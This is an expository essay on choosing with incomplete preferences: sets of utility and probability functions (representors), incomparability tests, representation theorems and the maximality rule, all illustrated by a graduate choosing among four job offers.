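# Choosing with a set of utility functions: representors and the maximality rule

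## Menus, utility functions and options that cannot be ranked

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. In the standard version, a single utility function represents the agent's wants, and the agent should choose the option that scores highest. Some agents have no such function. A person torn between two careers may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. Economists, statisticians and philosophers model such a person with a set of utility functions, a set of probability functions, or a set of pairs of the two. One proposal for how the person may choose is the maximality rule, which permits any option unless some other single available option scores higher on every member of the set.

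### One scale of value

A graduate has four job offers: trainee at a law firm (Law), accompanist at a conservatory (Conservatory), teacher at a school (Teaching) and administrator in the conservatory's concert office (Administration). Each offer is an option, and the set of options open to her in one decision is a menu. Her menu has four members, and it would have three if the school withdrew its offer.

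Suppose for now that one utility function captures everything she cares about, and that it gives Law 10, Conservatory 3, Teaching 5 and Administration 2. A choice function is a rule that takes a menu and returns some of its options, called the permitted set. One such rule returns whatever has the highest utility. From her four offers it returns Law alone, and if the law firm withdrew its offer, it would return Teaching alone. If two offers tied for the highest utility, it would return both, and she could take either.

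A mixture is a lottery that yields one of several options with stated chances. Its expected utility is the average of the options' scores, weighted by their chances. If she tosses a fair coin and takes Law on heads and Conservatory on tails, the expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5. The calculation is the same when the chances come from her own beliefs. Suppose the firm will keep her only if she passes an exam, she puts her probability of passing at 0.8, and failing would leave her with Administration. Accepting the firm's offer then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

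Mixtures also give the numbers their meaning. A ranking of the four offers fits the scores 10, 5, 3 and 2 and the scores 100, 99, 98 and 1 equally well, and the economists known as ordinalists wanted to give up numerical utility altogether. But according to Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent's utilities than a ranking does, and John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

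To get Teaching's score of 5, we fix Law at 10 and Administration at 2, then ask the graduate to compare Teaching for certain with a lottery that yields Law with chance p and Administration otherwise. We raise p from zero until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/8, Teaching scores 5, because 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5. The two end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Doubling every score, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the preferences they represent over offers and lotteries.

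### Neither better nor equal

That procedure works only if she has an answer every time, and von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that she does. Under their completeness axiom, for any two options x and y, an agent holds that x is at least as good as y, that y is at least as good as x, or both. If she holds only one of these, she has a strict preference, and if she holds both, she is indifferent. The axiom allows no other possibility. Together with the axioms of transitivity (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z), independence and continuity, completeness guarantees a single utility function whose expected value ranks every option and every lottery over options.

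Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not think it obvious that people's preferences are complete. They allowed that it may be more realistic to include people who can say neither which of two alternatives they prefer nor that the two are equally desirable, in a passage quoted at the start of *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020). *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this assumption. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because, like the others, it is inaccurate about real life, but unlike them, he found it hard to accept even as a norm.

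In a medical example from Karni and Vierø, one treatment offers 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality and another offers 15 years at 90 percent. A health economist can multiply years by quality to get 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, and so rank the longer life higher. A patient who still finds the choice hard after seeing this calculation may doubt that years and quality trade off at that rate, or at any exact rate.

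Such a patient is easy to mistake for an indifferent one, since neither has a preference. According to the philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an indifferent person has determined that the options are equally preferable, whereas an undecided person has not.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose the graduate prefers neither Law nor Conservatory, and the firm then adds a few hundred pounds to the salary. Call the improved offer Law+. She certainly prefers Law+ to Law. If she had been indifferent between Law and Conservatory, she would also have to prefer Law+ to Conservatory. If she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent. Two options are incomparable for an agent who prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. When options are incomparable, a small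 and undoubted improvement to one of them, called a sweetening, need not settle the choice.

The test has a long history, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career, Raz thought, would not thereby become better than the musical one. Ruth Chang later gave the reasoning its usual name, the small-improvement argument. (Many philosophers, Raz among them, say "incommensurable" where economists say "incomparable", and Chang reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation of value between them at all.)

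Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, identify the one condition the argument needs: if an agent strictly prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, then she strictly prefers x to z. The graduate strictly prefers Law+ to Law. If she were indifferent between Law and Conservatory, she would, by this condition, strictly prefer Law+ to Conservatory. She does not, so she is not indifferent between Law and Conservatory. She has no strict preference between them either, so the two are incomparable for her.

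Anyone willing to drop transitivity can keep completeness. The graduate is then indifferent between Law and Conservatory, and between Law+ and Conservatory, yet prefers Law+ to Law. Van Hees and colleagues point out that this ranking contains no loop of strict preferences, so it still has a best option on the menu of three. Thomas Raleigh argues that if we assume completeness instead, the same judgements imply that transitivity fails. He infers that the argument cannot decide between the two axioms, and that only an independent reason for preferring one to the other could.

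He is right about the logic, but there is a fairly good reason to keep transitivity. If indifference is, as Kaplan thought, a judgement that two things are equally good, then anything better than one of them should be better than the other. Someone who gives this up to save completeness is using "indifferent" to mean little more than "has no strict preference", and still needs the distinction that the test was meant to draw, under another name.

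Other critics accept the judgements in Raz's example but explain them differently. The chooser may have a definite ranking and not know it. The philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, and that it is indeterminate which career is better. Chang's own view is that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On all three explanations the chooser has no ranking to go on, which is what matters most for a theory of choice.

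### From one function to a set

One utility function cannot describe such a chooser, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The remedy is to use a set of functions, called a representor. The term comes from the theory of belief, where the same difficulty arises. The usual model of belief is a probability function, which gives every proposition a number between 0 and 1. Elliott's *How to Read a Representor* considers two propositions: that the next card from an old pack, missing an unknown number of unknown cards, will be a heart, and that the world's population in 2100 will exceed 12 billion. A single probability function fixes exactly how many times more confident you are in one than in the other, and few people would say that describes them.

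The alternative is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. In 1990 Bas van Fraassen named this set the person's representor, and Isaac Levi called it a credal set. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that whatever holds across all the functions in the set holds of the person. Suppose the functions give snow in London on New Year's Day probabilities between 0.1 and 0.4, and snow on Midsummer's Day probabilities between 0.01 and 0.05. Then the person is more confident of snow at New Year, since every function gives it a higher probability, but no single number is her degree of confidence in it.

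Elliott thinks it can be misleading to picture the representor, as many do, as a committee that holds an opinion only when its members are unanimous. Each member assigns exact probabilities, so all the members agree that there is some exact ratio of confidence between any two propositions, even though the set was supposed to avoid such ratios. It is harder to say what it means for a function to belong to the set, and the answer bears on how wide the set should be.

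The idea applies to utility as well as belief. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that a theory was still possible without completeness, and that it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", a list of scores instead of one. They did not develop this theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did so decades later in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, using a set of utility functions, which can also be called a representor.

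Beliefs and tastes can also be unsettled together. Karni and Vierø treat them as separate sources of incompleteness that generally interact, and in the representation they use, each member of the set is a pair, one probability function and one utility function. Return to the law firm's exam, and let the graduate's representor contain two probabilities of passing, 0.5 and 0.8. Let it also contain a second utility function, by which Law scores only 2 and Administration 8. The firm's offer now has four expected utilities:

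| Probability of passing | Law 10, Administration 2 | Law 2, Administration 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

A higher chance of passing raises the offer's value according to one utility function and lowers it according to the other. Better evidence about the exam would narrow the gap between the rows but not between the columns.

### The four offers, scored twice

The graduate in that example is not sure how much music should count in her life. If it counts for little compared with income and security, the function already described, u₁, represents her values. If it counts for a great deal, a second function, u₂, represents them.

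| Offer | u₁ (income and security count most) | u₂ (music counts most) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 2 |
| Conservatory | 3 | 9 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 |
| Administration | 2 | 8 |

Each column evaluates the offers with everything taken into account, rather than scoring pay or music alone, and could serve as the utility function of a perfectly decisive person. The graduate's trouble is that she cannot choose between the two functions. The pair passes the small-improvement test, as it should. A raise that lifts Law to (10.2, 2.2) is an improvement under both functions, but Law+ still has lower utility than Conservatory under u₂.

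The most familiar explanation of how a sensible person might come to have two utility functions is that she values things of different kinds. Pluralists about value, such as Isaiah Berlin, hold that there are several basic values and no master value behind them. Pluralism alone does not make options incomparable, but most of the persuasive examples of incomparability set one kind of value against another. She might instead lack experience. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, describes a college graduate who cannot evaluate precisely how attractive life as a physician would be. He argues that even an ideal agent, who knows her own mind and reflects without effort, may be left with imprecise utilities, because thinking harder cannot replace experience she has not had.

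The agent may also be a group. In a 2002 draft, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok mention coalitions in bargaining, where each member brings a utility function and the coalition's preferences are incomplete as a result. A couple deciding which of them should move for work would be another example, even if both partners know what they want.

Averaging the two utility functions with equal weights gives 6 for both Law and Conservatory, and 5 for both Teaching and Administration. The average is itself a single utility function, and it represents the graduate as exactly indifferent between Law and Conservatory, so the raise that takes Law to (10.2, 2.2) should make her prefer Law, 6.2 to 6. If it doesn't, the average misdescribes her preferences. Equal weighting is also less neutral than it looks, because a utility scale has no natural unit. If we double every u₂ score, u₂ still represents the same preferences,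 but Law now averages 7 and Conservatory 10.5. One function would be enough if she made up her mind about how much music matters. Until she does, any weighting an adviser picks reflects the adviser's judgement rather than hers.

The firm wants a reply by Friday. When she had only u₁, she could take the offer with the highest score. Now Law is best under u₁ and Conservatory is best under u₂, and no offer is at least as good as all the others under both. One common view, that a choice is justified only when the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative, seems too severe here, because she could not justify taking any of the four offers and she cannot turn them all down. Administration, at least, looks like a mistake, since Conservatory outscores it under both functions. Teaching is harder to judge, because it is best under neither function, but neither Law nor Conservatory outscores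 it under both. Which of these jobs may she take?

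## How a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences

Which jobs the graduate may take depends on her preferences among them. An agent has a unanimous preference for x over y when every function in her representor gives x a higher expected utility than y. The four offers make six pairs, and the graduate has a unanimous preference in only one of them, Conservatory over Administration. In each of the other five, one offer scores higher under u₁ and the other under u₂.

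### Transitive but incomplete

Unanimous preference is transitive, because if every function scores x above y and y above z, then every function scores x above z. Lack of preference is not transitive, as the example of the law firm's raise showed.

Indifference therefore cannot be defined as the lack of a preference. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 1995) defines it by substitution. An agent is indifferent between two lotteries if swapping one for the other inside any mixture never changes her preferences between that mixture and anything else. Law and Conservatory fail this test even without mixing, because she prefers Law+ to Law but not to Conservatory.

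The definition of unanimous preference also applies to lotteries. When u₁ was her only utility function, the graduate was indifferent between Teaching and a lottery that yields Law with chance 3/8 and Administration otherwise, and she would have preferred the lottery at any higher chance of Law. Now that she has both functions, a lottery with chance p of Law has an expected utility of 2 + 8p under u₁ and 8 − 6p under u₂. Both exceed Teaching's 5 when p is between 3/8 and 1/2, so she prefers the lottery in that range. She has no preference when p is below 3/8, because the lottery is worse than Teaching under u₁ but better under u₂, or when p is above 1/2, because the reverse is true.

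### A single function that respects her preferences

In 1962, Aumann also used a single function, but with a weaker requirement. If the agent prefers p to q, the function must give p the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, it must give them the same. The converses need not hold, so p can have the higher expected utility even if she doesn't prefer it. For the graduate, the average of u₁ and u₂ meets this requirement, since whatever scores higher under both functions also scores higher on average. So does a 90-to-10 weighting.

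Such a function is useful in practice because, as Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, the agent prefers nothing on a menu to an option that maximises it there. But the equal average also ranks Law above Teaching, by 6 to 5, although she has no preference between them. Given only the average, we could not tell her from someone with complete preferences whose only utility function is that average. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's main complaint is that the function contains strictly less information than the preferences.

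Proving that such a function exists takes some care. In 1964 Aumann published a correction because one theorem in the original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use their own stronger continuity axiom to show that a suitable function exists for a wide class of lotteries. They build it by adding up many utility functions, with weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge.

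Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, test whether a partial list of weak and strict preferences can be extended to a complete, transitive ranking that never places a mixture of two options below the worse one. If n options on the list are strictly preferred to something, their algorithm needs at most n checks, while the direct method could need 2ⁿ. If the list passes, it is consistent with such a ranking, but the agent need not hold that ranking.

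### The theorem and its proof

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) represent an agent's preferences with a set U of utility functions. The agent holds p to be at least as good as q if and only if every function in U gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The condition has to hold in both directions for U to recover the preferences exactly. Their theorem shows that the preferences with such a set are those that satisfy the usual axioms, except possibly completeness.

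The relation "at least as good as" must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. It must also satisfy independence: if p is at least as good as q, then a mixture of p with any third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of q with that lottery. Independence is plausible for lotteries because only one component of a lottery ever comes about. It would be a bad axiom for mixed drinks. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's tastes obey it for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Finally, the relation must be continuous: if the sequences pₙ and qₙ converge to p and q, and each pₙ is at least as good as qₙ, then p is at least as good as q.

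Any set of utility functions produces preferences of this kind, because expected utility is an average and weak inequalities are preserved in the limit. The converse, that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by such a set, is harder to prove and requires a geometric argument.

If the jobs are listed in the order Law, Conservatory, Teaching, Administration, a lottery is a list of four chances that add up to 1, and a swap of one lottery for another is a list of four changes that add up to 0. Giving up Teaching for a lottery with a 0.4 chance of Law and a 0.6 chance of Administration is the swap (0.4, 0, −1, 0.6). The graduate welcomes it because it raises her expected utility from 5 to 5.2 under u₁ and from 5 to 5.6 under u₂. Independence and continuity together imply that whether she welcomes a swap doesn't depend on its size or on the lottery she starts from. So she also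 welcomes a tenth of this swap, (0.04, 0, −0.1, 0.06), from any lottery with at least a 0.1 chance of Teaching.

The swaps the agent accepts, taken at every scale, form a convex cone, because the sum of two acceptable swaps is acceptable and so is any positive multiple of one. Continuity makes the cone closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. Proving that it is closed is the difficult step when there are infinitely many prizes.

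A swap that the graduate does not accept, such as giving up Conservatory for Law, (1, −1, 0, 0), lies outside the cone. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat surface through the origin with the whole cone on one side and this swap strictly on the other. Four numbers, one for each job, fix the surface. We can find which side a swap is on by multiplying each of its entries by the number for that job and adding the results. If we take the four numbers as utilities, this sum is the change in expected utility. The numbers are therefore a utility function under which no accepted swap is a loss, but this swap is. For the graduate, u₂ is such a function, since moving from Conservatory to Law lowers her utility under u₂ by 7. For the opposite swap, u₁ is such a function. If we collect one of these functions for every swap she does not accept, the resulting set represents exactly her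 preferences.

If her preferences are complete, one function is enough and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The result covers finite sets of prizes and many infinite ones. But McCarthy and colleagues found that on every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy independence and a standard, weaker continuity axiom, yet no set of utility functions represents them.

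*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) builds the cone from formal trades, such as "two of a, minus three of b", instead of lotteries. With finitely many options the cone is always closed, so a set of functions always exists and linear programming can work with it. But the set is much wider when the agent has not ranked any lotteries. If we knew only that the graduate prefers Conservatory to Administration, we would have to admit every function that scores Conservatory at least as high as Administration. Her preferences over lotteries narrow the set to u₁, u₂ and their combinations.

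### Different sets for the same preferences

The theorem promises a set without making it unique. Here are the graduate's two functions beside three others:

| Offer | u₁ | u₂ | 2u₁ + 1 | u₂ − 2 | u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 12 |
| Conservatory | 3 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Administration | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The functions in the last three columns represent exactly the same preferences as {u₁, u₂}, though the two sets have no member in common. Stretching or shifting a function does not affect which lottery it scores higher, and a lottery that scores higher under both u₁ and u₂ must score higher under their sum. The set {u₁, u₁ + u₂} does not represent the same preferences, because Law scores higher than Teaching under both of its functions (10 to 5 and 12 to 10), and the graduate does not prefer Law to Teaching.

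Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok state that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if the same procedure turns both into the same collection. The procedure forms every sum of a set's members with non-negative weights, adds any constant, and includes the limits of such sums. The resulting collection is also the largest set that represents those preferences. We cannot recover u₂ from u₁ and u₁ + u₂, because that requires subtracting u₁ and the weights cannot be negative. If a set has a single member, the procedure yields only that function's non-negative multiples, plus any constant.

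So there is little point in asking whether the average of u₁ and u₂ is really one of the graduate's utility functions. For comparisons between two lotteries it makes no difference, and we may always take the set to be convex, which means that it contains the averages of its members. (Her choices from menus of three or more options can make a difference, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show for sets of probabilities.)

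### Functions that miss a strict preference

In the theorem, p is strictly preferred to q when no function scores p lower and at least one scores it higher. This is slightly weaker than requiring every function to score p higher, because it allows some functions to tie. For example, when the chance of Law is exactly 3/8, the lottery between Law and Administration scores 5 under u₁, the same as Teaching, and 5.75 under u₂, which is higher than Teaching. The graduate therefore strictly prefers the lottery, but if she chose by u₁ alone, she could take Teaching and go against her own preference.

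Evren proved that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose that a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes the limits of its members) represents an agent's preferences through weak inequalities, and that whenever she strictly prefers one option to another, every function in the set scores it higher. Then either her preferences are complete or she has no strict preferences. In the lottery example, suppose we lower the chance of Law from 0.4, where the graduate prefers the lottery, to the last point where she still holds the lottery at least as good as the alternative. Some function must score the two options equally there, or we could lower the chance further. If another function still scores the lottery higher, she strictly prefers it, but the function with the tie does not reflect that preference.

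Evren's repair uses strict inequalities. The agent prefers p to q if and only if every function in a compact set scores p higher, which is unanimous preference as defined above, and she is indifferent if and only if every function scores them equally. The axioms change to match. If she prefers p to q, she must also prefer r to q for every lottery r close enough to p. And if lotteries better than q and lotteries worse than q both come arbitrarily close to p, she must be indifferent between p and q.

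The set is also closer to unique. If we fix the scores of two options that the agent ranks strictly at 1 and 0, any two compact sets that represent her preferences differ at most by weighted averages of their members and limits of those averages. With Conservatory at 1 and Administration at 0, the graduate's u₁ becomes (8, 1, 3, 0) and her u₂ becomes (−6, 1, −3, 0), in the order of the table. These two functions form the smallest such set, and all their weighted averages form the largest.

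However, at a chance of exactly 3/8, Evren's agent does not prefer the lottery to Teaching, although the lottery is better under u₂ and no worse under u₁. Evren concedes that this is a disadvantage if we read the theory as a norm, but thinks it reasonable in an analytical tool. It matters little for the graduate, who has no ties among her four offers and would meet one only if the chance were exactly 3/8 or 1/2.

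Compactness is a more serious restriction in an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues. An agent knows only that a prize is better than the worst outcome and worse than the best. If the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, her representor contains a utility function for every score the prize could have strictly between 0 and 1. She prefers the prize to the worst outcome for certain, but not to a lottery that gives a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Evren's axioms exclude her, and so does the usual continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which is why Seidenfeld and colleagues weaken that axiom. But Evren's axioms allow an agent whose lowest score for the prize is, say, one in a billion, and the two agents seem equally possible to me.

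Another solution is to give up compactness. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, take a function that respects every strict preference, such as u₁ + u₂, and add small positive multiples of it to each member of the set. Every function in the new set then respects every strict preference, and because the multiples can be as small as we like, the set still represents the original preferences through weak inequalities. But the set no longer contains u₁, only functions arbitrarily close to it. Evren shows that with such sets, a lottery may be best under none of the functions even though the agent prefers nothing to it.

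### Sets of probabilities

The same geometry works when the agent's values are settled but her beliefs are not. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which had circulated since 1986, uses one utility function and a closed convex set of probability functions. The agent prefers one gamble to another if and only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. Bewley derives this rule from the axioms of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) for acts whose outcome is a lottery that depends on the state of the world. He keeps completeness only for tastes, so an agent who knows the state can rank all acts.

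Suppose the graduate puts her chance of passing the law firm's exam anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she passes. Assume her utility is linear in money for sums this small. She prefers buying the ticket to not buying it at any price below £5, since its expected value is at least £5 under every probability in her set. If she owns the ticket, she prefers selling it to keeping it at any price above £8. Between £5 and £8, she neither prefers buying to not buying nor prefers selling to keeping. An agent with one probability would have a single price at which she switched from buying to selling.

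Bewley uses this gap to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet. In the standard theory, two colleagues with the same aims and information who favour different decisions must have different probabilities, and should be willing to bet with each other. With sets of probabilities, they bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it exceeds the other's highest. A friend who puts the graduate's chance between 0.6 and 0.9 is more optimistic than she is, but their ranges overlap, so there is no bet that both want.

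These preferences do not determine whether she buys the ticket for £6. Bewley adds an inertia assumption that she keeps to the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. He also allows that a person may feel strongly about two options that the model leaves unranked, and may choose between them erratically, because the model is meant to explain only some of her choices. Experiments to detect such preferences have to account for this.

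### Between "every" and "some"

The strictest way to use the set is to count one gamble as at least as good as another only if every probability function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The most lenient way requires this of only one function. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the lenient rule in 2011, calling the resulting preferences justifiable. It always yields a complete ranking, because any single probability function gives one of the two gambles at least as high an expected utility as the other. But the ranking need not be transitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita 2025) examines rules between these two.

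Nakamura and Yanagita's general model has several sets of probabilities. Suppose the graduate, with u₁ as her only utility function, asks two advisers about the exam. Anna puts her chance of passing between 0.7 and 0.8, and Ben puts it between 0.3 and 0.5. With Administration as the fallback, the firm's offer is worth 7.6 to 8.4 by Anna's probabilities and 4.4 to 6 by Ben's. Teaching is worth 5. If the graduate pools all the probabilities and demands unanimity, neither the offer nor Teaching is at least as good as the other. If she needs only one probability in favor, each is at least as good as the other, and she is indifferent. In the general model, one gamble is at least as good as another if at least one adviser finds it so under all of that adviser's probabilities. Anna finds the offer at least as good as Teaching. Neither adviser finds the reverse, since even Ben's range includes 0.5,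 which makes the offer worth 6. So the graduate strictly prefers the offer.

The model can still produce intransitive judgements. The graduate could rely on Ben to judge a sure 6.1 at least as good as the offer, and on Anna to judge the offer at least as good as a sure 7.5, even though 7.5 is better than 6.1. Nakamura and Yanagita propose a weak form of transitivity that rules out only this kind of reversal, between two sure things by way of a gamble. They prove that it is equivalent to adding a second test, that every adviser must have at least one probability that supports the judgement. The offer then fails against 7.5, because its value is never above 6 on Ben's probabilities. Requiring completeness instead makes it enough to pass either test. If we impose both conditions, the agent has to average the results of the two tests. Anna's worst case for the offer is 7.6 and Ben's best case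 is 6, so the graduate would treat it as equal to a sure 6.8, a precise value that doesn't come from any single probability.

A similar result holds when the members of a group have sets of utility functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, assume that a group holds x to be at least as good as y whenever all its members do. Under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is then a weighted sum of functions, one from each member. But the group's set need not include a weighted sum for every combination of its members' functions. Kurata and Nakamura add the principle that if no member holds x to be at least as good as y, the group must not either. The group's set must then include some weighted sum for every combination, provided that all the members' functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way.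 If all the members share one set, the two principles together require the group to have that set too.

The weights a group gives its members can depend on which utility functions the members have. In an example from Danan and colleagues, the second of two members has two utility functions, a and b. The group gives this member a weight of 1/4 with a and 3/4 with b. Separate lists of permitted weights and permitted functions can't describe this group, because they would allow every combination of the two. The same problem arises when beliefs and values vary together.

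### Beliefs paired with values

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates "indecisiveness in beliefs", which is Bewley's case, from "indecisiveness in tastes", where there is one probability function and a set of utility functions. For an agent with both, Seidenfeld and colleagues use a set of probability-utility pairs, which they found can have an odd shape.

Suppose the graduate and her partner decide about her job together. The conservatory is waiting to hear about a grant. One partner has utility function u₁ and thinks the chance of the grant is 0.5, and the other has u₂ and thinks it is 0.8. They compare a deal with a lottery. The deal gives her Conservatory if the grant comes and Law if it does not. The lottery gives her Law with chance 0.4 and Conservatory with chance 0.6, whatever happens to the grant.

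| Chance of the grant | Utility function | Deal | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | u₁ | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | u₂ | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.65 | average of u₁ and u₂ | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | u₁ | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | u₂ | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The first two rows show the two partners, who both prefer the deal. The third row averages their beliefs and their utilities, which gives the deal and the lottery equal expected utility. If the deal carried a small fee, worth 0.1 under either utility function, the lottery would have the higher expected utility in the third row, while both partners would still clearly prefer the deal. The compromise pair would then contradict a preference they share, so it cannot belong to a set that represents their shared preferences.

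Seidenfeld and colleagues cite their 1989 theorem that if two agents differ in both probabilities and utilities, but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way, then the only probability-utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are the agents' own. No compromise between the two agents therefore respects all those preferences. The set of pairs that do has only two separate points, so it is neither convex nor connected.

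This follows from the cone argument. Any way of scoring acts that respects everything the partners agree on must be a weighted sum of their two expected utilities. With equal weights of 1/2, the sum multiplies u₁ by 0.25 whether or not the grant comes, and u₂ by 0.4 if it comes and 0.1 if it does not. Music therefore counts four times as much, relative to income, when the grant comes as when it does not. No single utility function matches that, because the balance between u₁ and u₂ depends on the state of the world. The balance would stay constant only if the partners had the same probabilities or if one of them had no weight.

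Proofs that use separating hyperplanes need a convex set, so Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extend the agent's preferences step by step. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, can use separating hyperplanes because he first lets utilities depend on the state. The functions that represent the agent then form a convex set, and the probability-utility pairs are its members that split into one probability function and one utility function. To ensure that the pairs alone represent the preferences, Nau must strengthen the axiom that tastes are the same in every state. He warns that the split is partly a convention. An agent who cares twice as much about every prize in one state behaves exactly like one who thinks that state twice as likely relative to the others, so we cannot tell from preferences alone whether the probabilities are her real degrees of belief.

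A simpler approach would keep separate lists of probabilities and utility functions and allow every combination. Nau notes that this lacks a compelling axiomatic basis but arises naturally when people assess beliefs and values separately, as they often do in practice. Here it would add the last two rows of the table, where the lottery is better. Neither partner holds either of those combinations, and including them would erase the partners' shared preference for the deal. But for a graduate deciding alone, whose doubts about the grant are unrelated to her doubts about music, all four combinations are reasonable, and she has no preference between the deal and the lottery.

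## The maximality rule

The graduate has a unanimous preference between only two of her four offers, and the law firm still wants its reply by Friday. The maximality rule turns preferences like hers, however few, into a verdict on every offer. Say that y beats x when every function in the representor gives y a higher utility than x. An option is maximal on a menu if no single option there beats it, and the rule permits all the maximal options. In symbols, if A is the menu and U the representor, the permitted set is

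M(A) = {x in A : no y in A has u(y) > u(x) for every u in U}.

If the agent's beliefs are unsettled as well, we replace utility with expected utility and "every u" with "every probability-utility pair in the representor".

Conservatory beats Administration, by 3 to 2 under u₁ and by 9 to 8 under u₂, so the rule excludes Administration. No offer beats Law, which has the highest u₁ score, or Conservatory, which has the highest u₂ score. Teaching scores 5 under both functions. Law scores higher under u₁ but only 2 under u₂. Conservatory and Administration score higher under u₂ but only 3 and 2 under u₁. No single offer beats Teaching, so the graduate may take Law, Conservatory or Teaching.

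Teaching survives against Law because of u₂ and against Conservatory because of u₁. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, call a criterion of this kind local, because the function that ranks an option at least as high as a rival may differ from rival to rival. A global criterion, such as E-admissibility, requires a single function that ranks the option at least as high as every rival. No function in the set does this for Teaching.

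In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley distinguishes a strong reading of "permitted", on which all the permitted options are equally good, from a weak one, on which the rule only advises against the options it leaves out. A vegetarian who crosses every meat dish off a menu need not find the remaining dishes equally appealing. The graduate's three permitted offers are like those dishes, since the law firm's raise showed that she does not think Law and Conservatory equally good. So her preferences can explain why she turned Administration down, but not why she took Law rather than Conservatory. Richard Bradley (2015) points out in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that to explain such a choice we have to look to other influences, such as how someone framed it or which option caught her eye.

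When the representor has only one member, the maximality rule permits whichever options have the highest utility, so it extends the ordinary rule of maximizing utility. Adding a function can add permitted options but never remove them, because an option is ruled out only if some rival scores higher on every function.

### Maximal and optimal

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished maximal options from optimal ones in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every option on the menu according to every function. None of the graduate's four offers is optimal.

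Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, returned to the distinction because people often have to choose before they have finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". His example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two haystacks and starves because it cannot decide which is better. If the ass is indifferent between the haystacks, both are optimal and it has no reason to hesitate. Sen is more interested in an ass that cannot rank them. Suppose that it has two utility functions, which score the left haystack (2, 1), the right haystack (1, 2) and starving (0, 0). Neither haystack is optimal, since each scores lower than the other under one function. But both are maximal, and both score higher than starving under each function. The maximality rule therefore permits the ass to choose either haystack and forbids only starving, which is what happens if it waits for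 an optimal option.

An optimal option is always maximal, because nothing can beat an option that scores at least as high as every alternative under every function. But a maximal option need not be optimal when preferences are incomplete. Richard Bradley accepts that there may be situations in which every choice is wrong, but denies that incomparability could make them so. This seems right, because when neither of two options is worse than the other, any complaint the agent could make against one she could equally make against the other.

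The graduate's three permitted offers would all be optimal if we described her as indifferent between any two offers whenever neither beats the other. But her indifference would then not be transitive, which is the mistake the sweetening test exposes.

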